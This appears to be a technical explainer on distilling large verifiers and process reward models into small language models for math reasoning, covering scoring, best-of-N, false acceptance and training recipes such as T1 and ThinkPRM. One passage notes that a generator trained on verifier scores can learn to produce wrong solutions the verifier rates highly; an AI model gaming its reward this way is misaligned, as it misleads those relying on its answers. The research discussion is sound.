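# Distilling Large Verifiers into Small Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning

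## What does a verifier do, and why make a small one?

A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution to a mathematical problem, or a single step of it, is correct. The language model that writes the solutions is called the generator. If a generator writes ten solutions to the same problem, a few will often be right even when most are wrong, and a verifier can help find those few. Its scores can also guide the generator as it writes a solution, and they can serve as the reward when developers train the generator further.

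The most accurate verifiers have mostly been large language models, which are expensive to run. Researchers therefore train small open models, with about 0.4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to copy a large model's judgements. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's labels, scores or written reasoning. The student's reliability depends on its task.

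### One flawed solution, judged several ways

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix at 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but come 20% cheaper as a bundle. How much does he save? The bundle costs 16 dollars and the streaming services together 26, so the answer is 34. A language model reasoned like this instead:

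1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable.
2. Netflix costs 10 dollars and the bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
3. Streaming therefore costs 10 + 8 = 18 dollars.
4. Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

Every line of arithmetic is right. The mistake is one of reading: step 2 ignores the word "each".

An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and a good one would give step 2 a low score. Suppose its four scores are 0.99, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, where the last two are middling because those steps follow correctly from a wrong number. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the four scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies them, which estimates the chance that every step is correct and gives about 0.04 here. Other common rules take the lowest score (0.10), the average (0.57) or the score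 of the last step (0.60). With a pass mark of 0.5, this solution fails under the first two rules and passes under the other two.

Verifiers also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative verifier outputs a number without writing any reasoning. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested gave Tim's 42 dollars a score of 0.999. A generative verifier writes a rationale, which checks the solution, before giving a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to a final "Yes", averaged over several independently sampled rationales (32 by default). Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier checked the solution line by line, calculated the bundle at 16 dollars, marked the step incorrect and ended with "No". Its score for Tim's answer was 0.0015.

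The gap is sometimes narrower. For a solution with an algebra slip on a harder problem, about the equation of a line, the discriminative verifier gave a score of 0.827. The generative verifier gave 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5, but only just. Both had trained only on grade-school problems.

The two distinctions are independent, so a PRM may be discriminative or generative. In Tim's case, both verifiers gave the whole solution a single score, although one of them examined the steps before scoring it.

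### Checking an answer and checking the reasoning

If the correct answer is already known to be 34, comparing it with 42 shows that 42 is wrong. Much recent work on training reasoning models relies on this kind of check, usually with hand-written rules that decide whether two expressions are equal. These rules are brittle. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers struggle to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Sometimes no general rule could decide. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π may depend on the question. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a widely used rule-based checker agreed with the true labels in only 10 of the 168 cases (5.95%) in a benchmark called Principia VerifyBench.

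Developers therefore train models for answer matching too, and the literature also calls these models verifiers. Their task is different and mostly easier, because they are given the correct answer. When a user asks a new question, there is no reference answer, and the verifier has only the problem and the proposed solution. Formal mathematics avoids this difficulty because a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, but few solutions are written in a form that a proof checker can read.

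Matching final answers also doesn't check the generator's reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check open models' solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence of correct reasoning. This is a problem for training verifiers, because final answers are the easiest source of labels.

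### What the scores are for

Majority voting, the simplest way to use several samples, picks the most common final answer and needs no verifier. It takes little compute and works surprisingly well, and it is the baseline that any verifier has to beat. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

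Suppose a generator produces five solutions to Tim's problem. Three end in 42, with scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, and two end in 34, with scores of 0.90 and 0.80. Majority voting returns 42. So does best-of-N, because of a single inflated score. The weighted form gives 42 a total of 1.10 and 34 a total of 1.70, so it returns 34, the right answer. It can tolerate an occasional bad score, but it also lets a common wrong answer build up a higher total through repetition.

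Whether weighted voting beats best-of-N varies between studies. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-N for 1.5-billion-parameter generators on a competition exam when there were eight or more samples. Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM was a fine-tuned GPT-4, saw no noticeable gain from weighting. One plausible explanation is that voting helps most when the verifier is weak, which would make weighted voting the natural choice for small verifiers.

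A verifier can improve on majority voting when at least one sample is correct but the vote picks a wrong answer. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this room for improvement for small open models, using four samples per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct sample exceeded the accuracy of the majority vote by 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and 18 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. The gap is much larger with thousands of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on MATH the accuracy of the vote over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levels off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reaches 98%.

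A verifier can improve on majority voting only on problems that the generator usually gets wrong, where wrong solutions outnumber right ones. Where most samples are right, voting is already near-perfect, and the trained verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) added nothing to it.

The idea of training a model to judge solutions goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that also introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the known answer, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to solve the problems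 directly, a boost about equal to a thirtyfold increase in size. This comparison doesn't account for compute, since the small system generated and scored 100 solutions per problem and the large one generated only one. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues showed that step-level labels could improve a verifier further. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 samples per question to choose from, their process reward model (PRM) reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for their outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

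A PRM can also intervene before a solution is finished. In beam search, the generator proposes, say, 16 first steps. The PRM keeps the best four, the generator writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared such searches with best-of-N for generators from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Small generators did better with search, especially on harder problems, and large ones did better with best-of-N. Search depends more on the verifier, because its scores are used at every step. Search with several of the weaker 7- and 8-billion-parameter PRMs did worse than majority voting, and one of them gave high scores to short, wrong solutions.

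Finally, the score can be a reward in reinforcement learning, where developers adjust the generator to make high-scoring solutions more likely. The verifier's mistakes can then affect many answers, because the generator can learn to produce the kinds of wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### Why false acceptance matters

A verifier can fail a correct solution (false rejection) or pass a wrong one (false acceptance). When it has many samples to choose from, the two errors differ greatly in how much harm they do.

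Suppose a share $b$ of the generator's samples is correct. The verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $q$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, and the system submits a random pick from those it accepted. A given sample is then both correct and accepted with probability $bq$, and accepted at all with probability $s = bq + (1-b)f$. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer after N samples is

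$$\frac{bq}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it goes to 1 as N grows. What remains is the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

$$\frac{bq}{bq+(1-b)f}.$$

More sampling cannot lift accuracy above this limit. With $b = 0.3$, $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, accuracy is 54% with four samples and levels off at 63% by sixteen. Cutting $f$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the limit to 77%. Halving the other error, so that the verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions instead of 20%, raises it only from 63% to 66%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) likewise argue from experiments with code that a wrongly rejected solution matters little, since one can draw another, but no amount of computation removes the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

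The limit is lower on hard problems. If only 5% of samples are correct, a verifier with $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ has a limit of 17%. Reaching 81% with the same $q$ would require $f = 0.01$. So a false acceptance rate that seems acceptable on easy problems can be useless on hard ones, where the verifier is most needed.

The formula overstates the limit because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose the same average of 30% comes from a generator that gets 60% of its samples right on half the problems and none on the other half. The limit falls from 63% to 43%, and cutting $f$ to 0.1 raises it only to 46%. Real generators behave somewhat like this. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of 128 MATH problems.

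In practice, best-of-N also picks the top-scoring solution rather than a random accepted one, so its accuracy depends on how many of the very highest scores belong to correct solutions. That accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then declined, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that happens to score very well. Checking a solution again doesn't reliably help either. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so such mistakes depend more on the solution than on which judge checks it.

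### ProcessBench and its F1

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the generator as well as the verifier. ProcessBench tests the verifier alone. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed. The verifier has to identify that step or declare the whole solution correct. Later steps do not count, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

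The headline number is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the verifier locates the first wrong step in flawed solutions, and how often it passes correct ones. For a verifier that locates 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the correct solutions, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 + 0.9} = 0.72,$$

usually written as 72. The ordinary average would be 75. The harmonic mean leans towards the lower of the two figures, so a verifier that passes everything gets 0 and not 50.

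The F1 score gives equal weight to locating errors and passing correct solutions, but the two affect best-of-N differently. A strict verifier that locates 90% of the errors and passes 60% of the correct solutions scores 72, and so does a lenient one with those figures reversed. If we assume that a verifier accepts a solution whenever it fails to locate the error, the formula above with $b = 0.3$ gives a limit of 72% for the strict verifier and 49% for the lenient one. The 49% is a worst case, because a verifier may reject a solution while pointing at the wrong step. When choosing a verifier for best-of-N, it is therefore better to look at the two accuracies separately.

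### Why a large verifier defeats the purpose

People use small generators because they need little computing and run on modest hardware. Sampling many solutions reduces that advantage, and a large verifier can eliminate it. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) write in *T1* that large verifiers counteract "the efficiency benefits" of small models. For each token it reads, a 72-billion-parameter verifier does about 48 times as much computing as a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and in best-of-N it reads every sample. Hardware that can hold such a verifier could also hold a generator of the same size, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In tests by Liu and colleagues, that model solved 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems in more than four out of five attempts, without a verifier.

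The obvious economy is to let the small generator check its own work. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with the same candidates and the same prompt that they gave to a stronger outside model. The outside model beat the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on their three benchmarks. The generators checking themselves fell below the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. (The test set included altered problems that the outside model was known to answer correctly, but it still gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the unaltered ones.)

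Off-the-shelf small models were poor verifiers in other tests too. On ProcessBench, released in December 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average F1 of 5.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 32.6, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. Both small models could solve a good share of such problems themselves, so their poor verification was not only due to a lack of mathematical knowledge.

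Some evidence suggests that training can close part of the gap. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so a verifier need not be as large as the model it judges. They suggested that this may be because the verifier relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier on rationales written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The large model's judgement was needed only to make the training data.

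## How is a large verifier's judgement transferred to a small model?

To distil a verifier, developers start with a set of problems, usually the training split of a public dataset with known final answers. A generator writes several solutions to each problem, and the teacher judges them. The developers then fine-tune the student, adjusting its parameters in many small steps so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's judgement for the same problem and solution.

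The result depends most on the form in which the student receives the judgement and on which model writes the solutions that the teacher judges.

The balance of right and wrong solutions in the training data also matters. Gemini 1.0 Pro solves about 73% of GSM8K problems, so a student trained on its unfiltered solutions could be right about 73% of the time by accepting every solution. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem, and trained on equal numbers of each.

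### One flawed solution as training data

The table below shows what a student might receive for the solution to Tim's cable problem that goes wrong in step 2. The soft scores are the invented ones from the earlier example, and the last column gives a shortened rationale in the style of Zhang and colleagues.

| Step | Step label | Soft score | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cable costs 60 dollars | 1 | 0.99 | Correct. |
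| 2. The bundle costs 8 dollars | 0 | 0.10 | Incorrect. Two services at 10 dollars each cost 20, and 20% off leaves 16. |
| 3. Streaming costs 18 dollars | none | 0.60 | Incorrect. 10 + 16 = 26. |
| 4. Tim saves 42 dollars | none | 0.60 | Incorrect. 60 − 26 = 34. |
| Verdict | | | Is the answer correct (Yes/No)? No |

The labels locate the error, and the soft scores also show the teacher's confidence at each step. Only the rationale includes the reason the step is wrong, which is that the discount applies to 20 dollars, not 10.

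Step labels also require a rule for steps after the first mistake. Steps 3 and 4 in the table follow correctly from a wrong number and are left out of training. A developer could instead label them 0, because the solution can no longer be right. The student would then learn to score whether every step so far is correct, rather than whether the current step is correct.

### Learning from labels and scores

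A discriminative student has a score head, a small layer on top of the language model that turns its internal state at the end of a step into one number, $z$. The sigmoid function $r = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this number into a score between 0 and 1. For a solution with $K$ steps, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[t_k \log r_k + (1-t_k)\log(1-r_k)\Big],$$

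where $r_k$ is the student's score for step $k$ and $t_k$ is the target.

With step labels, every $t_k$ is 0 or 1, and confident mistakes add the most to the sum. If the student gives step 2 of Tim's solution, whose label is 0, a score of 0.99, that step adds 4.6, while a score of 0.5 would add only 0.69. An outcome reward model uses the same formula with a single score for the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues trained their discriminative verifier this way.

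With soft scores, $t_k$ is the teacher's probability and the formula stays the same. Each update changes $z$ in proportion to $t_k - r_k$, so the student's score moves toward the teacher's and stops changing when the two are equal.

Rounding the teacher's soft scores to labels can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the student gives step 3 a score of 0.70 and the teacher gives it 0.60. Training on the soft score lowers the student's score towards 0.60. If a developer rounds the teacher's score to 1, training on the same example raises the student's score towards 1, even though the teacher's score was barely high enough to accept the step.

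Soft scores have drawbacks too. A student that copies them well also copies the teacher's overconfidence. Soft scores also require a teacher that outputs probabilities, but commercial chat models mostly return text. With such a model, a developer can ask for a judgement of the same step several times and use the share of acceptances as the score.

### Learning from written checks

The rationale format comes from Zhang and colleagues, who treated verification as ordinary text generation. In their simplest version, which has no rationale, the verifier reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to answer with one word. Its score is the probability of "Yes". This version did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so replacing the score head with a word changes little. The large gains came when the verifier wrote out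 its checks before answering.

To train the full version, developers use the same loss as for any other text. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $x$ is the problem, $s$ the solution, and $v_1, \dots, v_T$ the tokens of the teacher's rationale including the final verdict, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(v_i \mid x, s, v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}).$$

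Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. After training, the student samples $M$ rationales $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(M)}$ of its own for each new solution, and its score is the average

$$r(x, s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, s, v^{(m)}).$$

The loss weights every token equally, and the verdict is only one token. In a rationale of 500 tokens, the other 499 show the student how to restate a step, redo a calculation and compare the results, which gives it much more to learn from than a label would. But the loss also falls when the student imitates the teacher's phrasing, and it has no term for whether a line of the rationale is true.

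The quality of the rationales depends on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues first considered asking Gemini 1.0 Pro to verify each solution and keeping the rationales with the right verdict. Many of these were poor, because guessing "Yes" or "No" gives the right verdict half the time. They got better rationales by also showing the teacher another solution that reached the correct answer and asking it to use this reference to find the faulty step. They removed the reference before training, so the student learned to produce the same text from the problem and the solution alone.

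The student learns to copy the judgements a teacher makes with an answer key, which are better than those the teacher makes without one. This probably helps explain why, on GSM8K, the fine-tuned students with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a verifier when it had no answer key and each model used the same number of votes. For the same reason, the teacher need not be stronger than the generator. In this experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales.

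The student's rationales use the heading "Expected Answer", which the teacher's prompt gave to the reference solution. The student has no reference, so it has to fill in that line itself, and it sometimes does so badly. In one GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The flawed solution correctly adds up the total as 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and gets 12%. The student rightly rejected the solution, with a score of 0.25, and correctly explained that the last step should use 1.5 hours, which gives 20%. But it also marked the addition as incorrect and proposed replacing it with the same sum.

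Zhang and colleagues also trained on several rationales for each solution, which improved accuracy, perhaps because the errors in individual rationales partly cancel out. They added correct solutions for the student to imitate, so that it practised solving problems as well as judging them. On GSM8K, the loss on these solutions had a weight of one quarter, which improved verification, but a much larger weight made it worse.

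### T1's recipe

The student models that Zhang and colleagues trained for mathematics had at least 2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues applied the same methods to three smaller models, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained both a generative verifier and a process reward model (PRM), using the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and the 7,500 in MATH.

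| | Generative verifier | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Student's output | Rationale, then "Yes" or "No" | A score for each step |
| Parameters trained | LoRA adapter of rank 64 | All, including the score head |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Score of a solution | Average probability of "Yes" over 8 rationales | Score of the last step |

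GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote eight completions per problem for the generative verifier, or about 60,000 rationales per dataset. One pass through a dataset takes about 3,750 updates of 16 examples, which Kang and colleagues ran on four graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 300,000 updates of 64 examples.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model without changing its original parameters. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

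$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. (This $r$ is the rank, not a score.) Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries. At T1's rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000, a sixteenth as many. With $\alpha = 128$, the formula multiplies the correction by two.

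Adapters suit T1 because one small model does several jobs. Without an adapter it writes solutions, with one adapter it writes rationales, and with another it writes short programs that check the arithmetic. A device therefore has to hold only one copy of the main parameters. The PRM, however, is a second complete model that has to fit in memory next to the generator, because Kang and colleagues followed earlier work on PRMs and fine-tuned the whole model.

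The PRM's teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of this field but 7 to 20 times the size of the students. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, it directly outputs a score for every step.

T1 uses the PRM's score for the last step as the score of the whole solution, so it matters how the teacher scores steps after an error. If the teacher gives step 4 of Tim's solution 0.60 because the subtraction is valid, a student that reproduces that score exactly will accept the wrong answer. This method works only if the teacher's score for the last step takes all the earlier steps into account.

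A stronger teacher with longer rationales would not necessarily have produced better students. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which a capable teacher's reasoning is too long or too complex for a small student to learn from. In the research it cites, small students learned more from shorter reasoning by smaller teachers. That finding is about solving problems and may not carry over to verification. Still, it is a reason to be careful about training a 360-million-parameter student on the very long reasoning of recent models. T1 limited training examples to 2,048 tokens.

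### Whose mistakes does the student learn from?

T1's loss for the generative verifier, written with $\pi$ for the small model before training and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; v \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid x, s)\big].$$

The small model writes a solution $s$ to problem $x$, the teacher writes a rationale $v$ about it, and the student learns to reproduce that rationale. (SmolLM2 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in either dataset, so Kang and colleagues trained it on solving problems as well.)

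The training solutions should come from a small model, even though having the teacher write them would be simpler and produce cleaner solutions, because small models make mistakes that large ones rarely make. In one of T1's test cases, a solution multiplies 37 by 2 and gets 374. GPT-4o-mini's solutions would contain few errors like this, so a verifier trained on them might learn to look for subtle reasoning errors but not to redo a simple multiplication, even though such slips would be common in the solutions it has to check.

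The training solutions should resemble the ones the verifier will judge later. In T1 the same small model writes and judges solutions, so its own solutions are the right training material. They would be the wrong choice for a small verifier that will judge another model's solutions. Zhang and colleagues' student models, for example, trained on solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro and then judged that model's solutions to GSM8K problems.

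The most direct test of this idea comes from outside mathematics. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. It first measured how well ten such agents checked their own work. The agents almost always ran some check once they had a complete solution, but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

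Luo and colleagues developed student-conditioned verification distillation, in which the student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with the same history. It checks the solution, repairs any faults and checks again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that ended in success and trained the student on the teacher's part alone, with the student's part as context.

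The student-conditioned method was compared with ordinary distillation, in which the teacher carries out the whole task and the student imitates all of it. Both methods used the same tasks and the same number of examples, about 7,500 per student. On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the smallest student, with 9 billion parameters, solved 26.6% before training, 27.7% after ordinary distillation, and 36.3% after the student-conditioned method. For two larger students, the student-conditioned method led by 8.2 and 4.5 points. The difference was even greater on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that was not part of the training. The 9-billion-parameter student's score fell from 62.0% to 36.1% after ordinary distillation, but only to 59.8% after the student-conditioned method.

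This comparison changes two things at once, because a student that imitates complete runs also learns the teacher's way of solving tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a narrower experiment with the same 9-billion-parameter student. In every condition, the teacher did the checking and the student trained only on that checking, while the source of the first solution varied.

| Who wrote the first solution | Tasks solved after training |
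|---|---|
| The student itself (9 billion parameters) | 33.3% ± 1.4 |
| A 27-billion-parameter model of the same family | 31.5% ± 4.2 |
| A 35-billion-parameter model of the same family | 31.8% ± 5.1 |
| The teacher | 29.2% ± 2.4 |

The student learned most from checks of its own solutions and least from checks of the teacher's. This supports the idea but doesn't settle it, because the 4.1-point gap between the two amounts to fewer than four of the 89 tasks, and each figure is an average of only three runs. The differences between the student and the two larger models in its family are well within the variation between runs.

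Its relevance to mathematics is also indirect. A terminal agent can run a program to see whether it fails, whereas a mathematical verifier can only read the text. Luo and colleagues also trained agents to check and repair their own work, not separate verifiers that score work they did not produce. Still, in mathematics too, what is worth checking depends on which mistakes are likely.

### Distillation on the student's own rationales

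T1 trains on student-written solutions, but every rationale in its training data is the teacher's. This creates a second mismatch. In training, the student predicts the next token of a rationale that the teacher has written so far. In use, it has to continue its own. If it writes early on that the bundle costs 8 dollars, it must carry on from a false statement, and it has seen few rationales that start that way. (A discriminative student avoids the problem because it writes nothing.)

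On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch. The student writes a rationale and learns from the teacher's token-by-token evaluation of it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that "on-policy" refers only to who wrote the text the teacher responds to. The teacher's feedback can take many forms.

In the most common form, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let $h$ stand for the problem, the solution and the part of the rationale that the student has written so far. For each possible next token $a$, the student assigns a probability $p_\theta(a \mid h)$ and the teacher assigns $p_T(a \mid h)$. The loss at that point is

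$$D(h) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid h)}{p_T(a \mid h)}.$$

Suppose the student has copied out step 2 of Tim's solution and is about to judge it. It gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 and "incorrect" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student writes "correct", the signal is log(0.1/0.7), or about −1.9, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "incorrect", the signal is log(0.9/0.3), or about +1.1, and training makes that word more likely. The student gets a signal like this at every token, whereas a reward for the final verdict would give it one signal for the whole rationale.

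The loss above, known as the reverse divergence, penalises a student for writing things that the teacher would not, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's rationales penalises it for missing things that the teacher might write. The reverse divergence may suit a small student, which can't reproduce everything a large model might write but can learn to avoid what the teacher judges wrong.

This form of training needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. GPT-4o-mini and T1's students don't meet these conditions. If a teacher returns only text, developers can instead ask it to correct or critique the student's rationales.

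A less obvious obstacle is that the teacher may follow the student's errors. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that when a teacher had to continue a student's flawed attempt at a mathematical problem, it tended to follow the error, even though it could identify the error when asked. In the proposed remedy, the teacher first critiques the attempt and the student rewrites it. The teacher then scores the revision with access to the critique, while the student trains without it. This improved results for two students on six mathematical benchmarks. A teacher might be misled in the same way by a half-finished rationale that already contains "step 2 is correct". As in Zhang and colleagues' use of reference solutions, the remedy gives the teacher extra information that the student doesn't get.

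The teacher's preferences can also be wrong. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) deal with this by sampling several answers to each problem and measuring whether the teacher favours the correct ones. If it does, training follows the teacher more strongly. If not, training follows it less or even moves away from it. Their students were also problem solvers, but the same check could work for verifiers, since a verdict on a solution is easy to mark as right or wrong when the problem's answer is known.

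Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no case of on-policy distillation from a large mathematical verifier to a small one. The closest work is *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used the method to train generative models that compare two answers and choose the better one. Su, Pan and colleagues first trained three teachers with reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, code and safety. A single student then wrote its own judgements, and the teacher for the relevant subject scored every token. All the models had 7 billion parameters, so the aim was to combine skills rather than shrink a model.

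In one set of experiments, the student nearly matched its mathematics teacher. Averaged over four mathematical test sets, it chose the better answer 86.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the teacher and 73.7% for the student before training. A student trained from a different starting model fell further short of its teacher, scoring 54.1% on the mathematical part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 62.8% for the teacher and 39.9% for the student before training.

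Su and colleagues mainly compared their method with reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once, and it usually did better. They did not compare it with plain fine-tuning on the teachers' written judgements, the method T1 uses, so we still don't know how much a small mathematical verifier would gain from practising on its own rationales.

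## How does the teacher's data shape the student's reliability?

The student is trained to match the teacher's labels, and nothing in training indicates which ones are wrong. Matching a wrong label lowers the loss as much as matching a right one, so the student also learns any mistakes in the training set.

Large models make many such mistakes on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models as verifiers on ProcessBench. The table shows three open models that have served as teachers.

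| Teacher | GSM8K: first errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |

Suppose a developer asks Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label 1,000 olympiad solutions, half of them flawed. At these rates, it would mislabel about 360 of the flawed solutions, by marking them correct or identifying the wrong step, but fewer than 50 of the correct ones. Most of the bad labels would train the student to miss errors. QwQ-32B-Preview would locate more of the errors but mark about a third of the correct solutions as flawed.

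A student can end up more lenient than its teacher. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step in 860,000 solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter discriminative student on all the labels. In each of the four parts of ProcessBench, the student located fewer errors than the teacher and passed more correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the share of errors located fell from 36.6% to 22.3%, while the share of correct solutions passed rose from 90.9% to 95.4%. Some of the loss probably comes from the format, since the teacher wrote out its checks and the student only gave scores. Still, the student was worse than the teacher at catching wrong solutions, which matters most for best-of-N.

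Developers can discard a teacher's bad judgements if they have a second source of information to identify them. Human annotation is the most trustworthy source.

### Filtering with human labels

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the individual steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. Its training part has about 98,000 whole or partial solutions and 712,000 step labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a small part of these labels to decide which of a teacher's rationales to keep. They called the resulting verifiers ThinkPRM. The pipeline works as follows:

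1. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, receives a problem and a solution from PRM800K. The prompt asks for a critique of each step, followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect", and tells the teacher to stop at the first incorrect step.
2. The teacher writes four rationales for each solution.
3. A script extracts the verdicts. It discards a rationale if any verdict is missing or malformed, if any verdict differs from the human label, or if the text is longer than 4,096 tokens.
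4. Collection stops at 1,000 rationales, 514 of them about flawed solutions and 486 about correct ones.
5. The script deletes whatever the teacher wrote after its last verdict.

The 1,000 rationales cover 869 different problems and contain about 8,100 step verdicts, of which 7.7% are "incorrect". They average 1,037 tokens.

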